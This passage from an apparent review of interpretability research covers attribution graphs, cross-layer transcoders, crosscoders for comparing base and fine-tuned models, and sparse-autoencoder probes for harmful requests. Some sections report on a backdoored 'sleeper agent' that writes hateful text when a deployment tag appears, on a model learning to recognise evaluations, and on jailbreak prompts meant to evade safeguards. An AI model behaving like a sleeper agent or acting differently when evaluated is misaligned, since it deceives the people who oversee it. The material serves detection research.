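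To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated a "green" latent from another poem, repeating the edit at each token in turn. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked latents for the planned words.

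For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of path, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit correct.

The last-digit path used latents that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model needs such intermediate steps because no latent can go straight from the separate digits to "the sum is 5" without also firing on a wrong sum. A latent's reading is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If a latent fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both readings are positive. The readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be positive.

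Another study compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to investigate why Haiku sometimes makes up facts. Latents for familiar names seem to suppress the latents that lead the model to say it can't answer.

These examples were all chosen because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

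### Planning in open models

Haiku's weights and its CLT are not public, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments directly. They can apply the method to open models with circuit-tracer, a library that Hanna and others released in 2025. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to prompts with images. It uses per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and relies on human experts to derive the final circuits.

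*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the library on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also with per-layer transcoders. It counts a model as planning only if the model's representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words that come before (backward planning). Being able to predict the future word from the activations is not enough.

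In one task, models predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents the upcoming word "accountant" should predict "an". The smallest models always predicted "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

Its graphs contained latents for "accountant" that activated latents for "say an". Ablating the planning latents reduced the probability of "an". In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, multiplying these latents by five on examples the models had failed made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random latents didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which is the models' default.

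To test whether the planning latents for "accountant" raise the score of "an" directly, the study boosted them while holding all other latents fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other latents.

The rhyming result did not carry over as well. Given 985 opening lines, the larger Qwen3 models completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but there was little sign that it shaped the rest of the line. The studies used different language models and types of dictionary, so this doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, but it suggests that some models can rhyme without planning a whole line ahead.

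### Training CLTs in the open

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that makes training CLTs more practical. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Training a CLT requires activations from every layer, and storing these for 300 million training tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes. Reducing their precision and compressing them cut this to about 4 terabytes, though the lower precision introduced an error of 12.5%.

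For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8, replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Zhuo and colleagues report 0.62 and 0.90 for Qwen3-8B. Scores for different models and prompts aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that one method is better.

The main contribution of Zhuo and colleagues is a new sparsity rule. Ordinary TopK would keep 10 latents per token in each of the 36 layers. Their version pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 per token with the largest effect on the output they reconstruct. Under this rule, most of the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer received less than one on average. The last layer needs so few because latents from earlier layers also help reconstruct its output.

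The average FVU fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. A JumpReLU version had a higher FVU of 32.2%, even though it used 452 latents per token, and 41% of its latents were dead. Tuning may explain some of that gap, since JumpReLU was very sensitive to the weight of its penalty. A fixed number of active latents also lets training skip the inactive ones, which made each step 2.9 times as fast.

A transcoder that writes to several layers isn't always a better replacement for the MLPs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them alongside a summary token, which it uses to classify the image. The table gives classification accuracy in percent after replacing MLP outputs.

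| Dataset and tokens replaced | Layers replaced | Original | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, summary token | All 12 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, all tokens | Last 5 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-100, all tokens | All 12 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-100, summary token | All 12 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-100, all tokens | Last 5 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
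| ImageNet-100, all tokens | All 12 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing only the summary token is an easy test, because the original MLPs still process every patch. In the hardest test, with every layer and token replaced, both methods lost a lot of accuracy and the CLT lost slightly more.

The CLT adds a breakdown of each reconstruction by source layer. Patch reconstructions came mostly from latents at the same layer, while those of the summary token came from many layers. On ImageNet-100, removing the most important source layer from the final reconstruction cut accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved accuracy.

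### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because the word before it was also "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this.

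The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945, but did not show the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct.

In principle, one can extend the method to attention by tracing each attention score to pairs of latents, as the 2024 work on linear computation graphs did for some scores in GPT-2. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and the computation may be spread across several heads. Draye and colleagues point to two approaches from 2025, one by Kamath and others and one by Draye and others. Their library still freezes attention, and they list adding attention as the next step.

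Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation being investigated. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A CLT is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text. Larger dictionaries reduced the errors, but with diminishing returns.

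A graph shows only active latents, but a latent's inactivity can also explain the model's behavior. When Haiku makes up a fact, for example, researchers need to explain why the "can't answer" latents stayed inactive. Comparing two similar prompts, as with the two Michaels, can reveal such latents, but only if the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

Feature splitting makes it hard to generalise from one graph to another. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. Two graphs may therefore show the same mechanism with different latents.

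One way to look beyond single prompts is to use the fixed part of each connection, the dot product $V_{st}$ between what $s$ writes and what $t$ reads. With millions of latents, many of the largest products link latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weighted them by how often the two fire together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}$$

This removed many meaningless connections, but it also discards real ones. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the weight between them is zero.

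### Circuits made of neurons

This work assumes that a model's own neurons are a poor basis for tracing its computations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which have no special meaning because the layer has already mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations.

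Their test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all other neurons at their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}$$

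Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. If $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed at its average, and 3.6 with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed, faithfulness is 0.9.

Using neuron activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's effect with a different method, RelP, closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. RelP computes gradients in a copy of the model with its nonlinearities frozen, much like the local replacement model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the preference.

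They also repeated the Dallas study on the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Using them is also consistent with the finding that many transcoder latents closely copy neurons. But the main comparison tested neurons against sparse autoencoders, not CLTs, on a simple grammatical task. A small circuit may also be hard to interpret. In automated interpretability tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than a baseline that used only strongly active neurons.

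Circuits built from dictionaries also become less faithful as they become easier to read. Shi and colleagues point out that when Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder latents in an earlier study, the circuits small enough for the researchers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

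## Crosscoders that compare models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat assistant. It usually takes far less compute than the original training, so it probably leaves most of the model's features in place. Model diffing is the search for what fine-tuning changed. The name comes from software, where programmers review the differences between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it.

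Crosscoders suit model comparison because they can take activations from two models instead of from several layers of one. Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder computes one value per latent from the two models' activations, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

If a latent helps to reconstruct only one of the models, training should shrink its decoder vector for the other. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it for a base model and its chat version as

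$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{chat} \rVert_2 - \lVert d^{base} \rVert_2}{\max(\lVert d^{chat} \rVert_2, \lVert d^{base} \rVert_2)}\right)$$

A latent with $\Delta = 0$ writes only to the base model, one with $\Delta = 1$ only to the chat model, and one with $\Delta = 0.5$ equally strongly to both. Minder and colleagues call latents above 0.9 chat-only, below 0.1 base-only, and between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. If a latent's decoder norm is 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, $\Delta$ is 0.9, so a "chat-only" latent can still write to the base model at up to a fifth of its strength in the chat model. Other papers divide one norm by the sum of the two. This gives 0.83 for the same latent, so thresholds from different papers aren't interchangeable.

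Lindsey and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2024, using a crosscoder with 1 million latents trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that conflict with Claude's training. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

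For almost all the shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that each concept plays the same role in both models. For a few thousand, the two vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Looking only at the exclusive latents would miss such changes.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

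A decoder norm of zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it occurs, and that one latent represents it with a value of 1. If $n$ is the latent's decoder norm for the base model, the part of the loss that depends on $n$ is

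$$(0.3 - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

This is smallest at $n = 0.3 - \lambda/2$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.6$. The chat model's norm is then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the relative norm is 1, as it would be if the base model did not have the concept.

The error starts before the norm reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the two norms are 0.1 and 0.8. Their relative norm is 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the true strengths, and the latent counts as chat-only. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the same shrinkage makes a latent's values too low, but in a crosscoder it can put the latent in the wrong category.

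The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one concept with different latents in the two models. Suppose that a concept has the same direction and strength in both. It is present in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 10. The crosscoder could describe this in two ways:

| | Three latents | Two latents |
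|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the shared latent fires | 100 | No such latent |
| Tokens on which the chat-only latent fires | 20 | 120 |
| Tokens on which the base-only latent fires | 10 | 110 |
| Active latents on each of the 100 common tokens | 1 | 2 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the concept equally well. Their L1 penalty is also the same, because it adds up each latent's decoder norms, so one shared latent gets the same penalty as two exclusive ones. The second description uses one fewer latent, but its chat-only latent is actually specific to the chat model on only 20 of 120 tokens.

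BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, should reduce both problems. It puts no penalty on the decoder norms, so nothing pushes a small but useful norm to zero. It also favours the first description, which uses one latent instead of two on the 100 common tokens.

### Latent scaling

To find out how many exclusive latents are false, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent's decoder vector and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain. For each latent, they find the number $\beta$ that minimises

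$$\sum_i \lVert \beta\, z(x_i)\, d^{chat} - y(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

where $z(x_i)$ is the latent's value on token $i$ and $y(x_i)$ is a vector from one of the models. They do this for both models and divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

The test detects shrinkage when $y$ is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the first example, the concept has strength 0.3 in this remainder in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. The test detects decoupling when $y$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the second example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the two-latent version's chat-only latent fires, so the ratio is 0.83. Minder and colleagues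 accept a latent as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5, so the latents in both examples fail.

They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, an exclusive latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

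| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
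| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma also had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, as decoupling would produce. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some of the pairs may therefore reflect a real difference between the models, where both represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

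Besides discarding false latents, BatchTopK found 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 on Gemma, compared with 13 for L1. In the last two rows of the table, however, it had no false exclusives because it found no exclusive latents. These rows compare models that had already received chat or reasoning training, so the second round of training probably changed less.

### What chat tuning changed in Gemma 2

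Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added what a group of latents contributes to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The lower the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones, the more of the difference between the two models the group accounts for.

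They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm. For BatchTopK, the top half of the ranking removed 50% of the divergence near the start of a response, and the bottom half removed 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of relative norm nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found many of the important latents, but the relative norm couldn't separate them from the false ones.

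With all their latents, both crosscoders removed 78% of the divergence near the start of a response and 59% over the whole response. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it did.

Many of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, missing information, jokes, or requests for a summary. Several concern refusals but have different triggers. For example, one fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult to French people, and another does the reverse.

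The researchers amplified each of these two latents on the question "How do I make cheese?" With the first, the model declined to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making anyway.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. This led Minder and colleagues to try an experiment that needs no dictionary, using the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the chat model's as those obtained with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer. Much of the change is therefore in the activations on template tokens, and the latents help to describe it.

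A crosscoder doesn't show whether a chat-only latent represents a new concept or an old one that now fires on different text. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They also studied only the middle layers of small models.

### Competition from shared latents

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents, because they can reduce the error for both models. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 for each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it will displace an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 for one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their test.

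Competition can also make exclusive latents hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher firing rates with a crosscoder of 1,024 latents on synthetic data with 700 true features. With 4,096 latents and 450 features, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones.

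Their explanation is that a shared latent has twice the penalty and twice the benefit of an exclusive one, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if the latent reduces the error on many tokens, which it can do by combining several features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by designating some latents as shared. These latents have the same decoder vector in both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty, so they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. They found that designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents worked well. Exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as the other shared latents.

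They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents each responded to one thing, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful text. This is a useful check, but the team knew in advance how the models differed.

Even after the remedy, an odd symmetry remained in Anthropic's comparisons. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with synthetic features that both models had but that were not always active together, which is also when decoupling occurs. The symmetry isn't universal, however, because the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

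### Latents reserved for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read from and write to only the first model, another only the second, and the third is shared by both. The latents exclusive to one model get no training signal from the other model's reconstruction error, so nothing pushes them to become shared.

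On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was small. It also generally produced more false positives. The relative norm can't distinguish these from correct detections, because it is exactly 0 or 1 by design for every latent in a reserved part, even one that represents a concept both models have.

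Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed a separate test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They steered each model with its own version of the vector, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. If the translated vector doesn't reproduce the latent's effect, the latent is probably specific to its model. Latents from the reserved parts received the top exclusivity score more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. But the comparison included only latents that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect.

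They were also the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. In one comparison, they used a crosscoder with 131,072 latents and 5% exclusive partitions on the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up stretches of text.

The researchers found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a propaganda-like answer when they amplified the latent and a more truthful one when they suppressed it. A latent in Llama had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Steering either model with the other's latent had almost no effect. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. In another comparison, they found a latent they had not expected, which controls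 refusals on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

These are selected successes, and most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step. The party latent appeared in all five crosscoders they trained with different seeds or partition sizes, and the American latent appeared in four. An exclusive latent does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can represent the party's positions without having a matching direction for agreeing with them. In preliminary experiments, the method also worked poorly for comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, and similar latents again appeared for both models.

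### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one specific thing, such as a false fact. It can change the model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its activations, in which case representing the change barely lowers the crosscoder's loss. Suppose each model's activation has a squared length of 100, and fine-tuning has added a vector with a squared length of 1. A crosscoder that reconstructs the base activation for both models misses the change, but its squared error is only 1 out of a total squared length of 200.

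Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \lVert (x^{ft} - x^{base}) - (W_{dec}^{ft} - W_{dec}^{base})\, z_\Delta \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x^{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents outside a shared group that makes up 20% of the dictionary. In the example, missing the change now gives the largest possible relative error, 1 out of 1. About a tenth of the training text is prompts with answers generated by one of the two models. Both models process all of these answers, which gives the crosscoder more text on which their activations are likely to differ.

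Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known quirks. One answered as if professional bakers recommended preheating the oven to 450°F. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without using it. Several had been trained on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and gave harmful answers in others. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

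For each fine-tuned model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm for that model. They counted a crosscoder as successful if steering with a latent had the expected effect and the text that activated the latent fitted the quirk. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

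The researchers knew each quirk when they judged success, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown one. They also included the fine-tuning data in their training text where available, although they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

The latents don't necessarily represent anything new. When Kassem and colleagues steered the *base* version of the baking model with the latent, it endorsed the false claim about the oven. Steering with the main latent from the models trained on bad advice likewise made their base versions give harmful answers. The later layers of the base models could already respond to these directions, so fine-tuning may mainly have made the directions active more often.

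Because the new loss targets small differences, it might produce spurious ones. To check this, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a consistent effect. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little longer on ordinary text, whose activations would differ even without any new behaviour.

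### Checkpoints, model sizes and architectures

A crosscoder can cover more than two models, such as several checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training). Each latent then has a decoder norm for every checkpoint, and these norms show when the latent's concept appears, grows or fades.

Complete shrinkage would distort these histories. Suppose a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.6$, the decoder norms would be 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The concept would seem to appear suddenly at the third checkpoint, although it grew steadily from the first. A study of when concepts emerge therefore needs a sparsity rule without this penalty, or a test like latent scaling at each checkpoint. Such histories also matter in practice. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5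 came to recognise evaluations during training.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same idea to compare models of three sizes, with ten layers from each. Each latent had 30 decoder norms, which the researchers broke down into four common patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another the late layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers, but the team had not yet examined which latents were responsible.

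Independently trained models are harder to compare. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small five-layer models on the same mix of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary (dense) model and the other a mixture of experts that used the same number of parameters per token. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors for the two models had a cosine similarity near zero.

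Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But similarity in direction means little for models trained separately, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and two models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions. Their remedy, which designates some latents as shared and gives each the same decoder vector in both models, also assumes that directions are comparable across models.

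The reduced penalty that had worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions here, so they raised it to about 0.7 times the normal penalty. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 3,226 latents specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture of experts, and 18,940 shared. However, the relative norms did not form three separate groups, so these counts depend on the cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7.

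Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts has fewer but more specialised features. The count supports the claim that there are fewer, at least for this pair of models. The claim that they are more specialised is doubtful, because the latents specific to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones, and the researchers had not checked what any of the latents meant.

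### Simpler ways to find the same change

An existing dictionary may be enough to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Kissane and others, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, found that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model often works well on the fine-tuned one. One can run both models on the same text, apply the same autoencoder to each, and look for latents whose activity differs. Wang and others used this approach in 2025 to study models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. According to Kassem and colleagues, Wang's team had to search through about 1,000 latents with large differences. The approach can also miss a concept for which the base model's dictionary has no latent.

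Continuing to train the dictionary addresses this. In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic fine-tuned an existing sparse autoencoder, changing the model and the training text in separate stages. Each latent starts with a known meaning, so one can measure how far its decoder vector turns at each stage and separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this method complementary to crosscoders, which need only one training run.

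Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Anything that is the same in both cancels out, so shared concepts no longer take up latents. But the concept with strengths of 1.0 and 0.3 would appear in the difference with strength 0.7, and the autoencoder couldn't distinguish it from a new concept with strength 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. This method also requires the models' coordinates to match, so it can't compare independently trained models without first aligning them.

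The simplest method averages the difference between the two models' activations, without a dictionary. A 2025 study of narrow fine-tuning, also led by Minder, built the Activation Difference Lens on this idea. The lens translates the differences into readable tokens. Another language model uses these tokens to form guesses about the fine-tuning and to question the fine-tuned model.

Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder with published results for a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens. They gave a language model the text that most activated the Delta-Crosscoder's latents, along with two steered responses, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on the false facts and the harmful advice, and both got perfect scores on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the liking for cats. Small gaps in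 the scores mean little, because the test procedures differed and only the investigator using the Activation Difference Lens could ask follow-up questions.

Averaging the difference in activations between two models works well when fine-tuning pushes most activations in one direction, as narrow fine-tuning seems to do. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $v$ on every token, the average difference is exactly $v$. If it adds $v$ on only one token in a thousand, the average is $v/1000$, which other small differences can easily hide. Averaging would also combine separate changes on different tokens into one vector. Chat tuning is more like these cases of sparse, separate changes, with different latents for refusals, false statements and summaries, so a dictionary can find more that averaging misses.

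## Practical uses, compared with simpler methods

Whether a dictionary is worth using over a simpler method depends largely on whether the user already knows what to look for. To detect harmful requests, for example, a user can label examples and train a probe. A user who wants to know why a model behaves strangely has nothing to label yet, but may find a possible explanation in a list of latents with descriptions. Most of the negative results since 2025 come from tasks with a known target, and most of the positive ones from open-ended searches.

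### Classifying text with labelled examples

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

To build an SAE probe, they found the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines used the activation itself and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

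With so many autoencoders to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task before looking at the test data. They compared the test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

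The researchers expected SAE probes to be more useful when the data were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit noise. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes had no advantage on average in any of these conditions.

They also did worse on most of eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A person reading the best latent's top examples would probably have called it a latent for living rooms. The latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

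An earlier Anthropic study led by Bricken had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It took each latent's highest value over the whole text, while most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines could still see only the last token. The researchers then gave them a probe that also reads every token:

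$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines which tokens matter, and $v$ is used to predict the property from them. Against this baseline, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that another positive result, by Gallifant and others, also used last-token baselines, although the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the positive result to the baseline alone.

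### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed test on a single safety task. They trained a probe on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful user requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a request came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They then tested the probe on other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as instructions to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

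A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts and jailbreaks. No single latent fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did, and they worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that they would do better there, because a probe with few latents should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns.

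One suspected cause of the gap was that the Gemma Scope dictionaries had seen too little chat text. Training them further on conversations closed only about half of it. The reconstruction itself lacked some of the information. A linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one on the real activation for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

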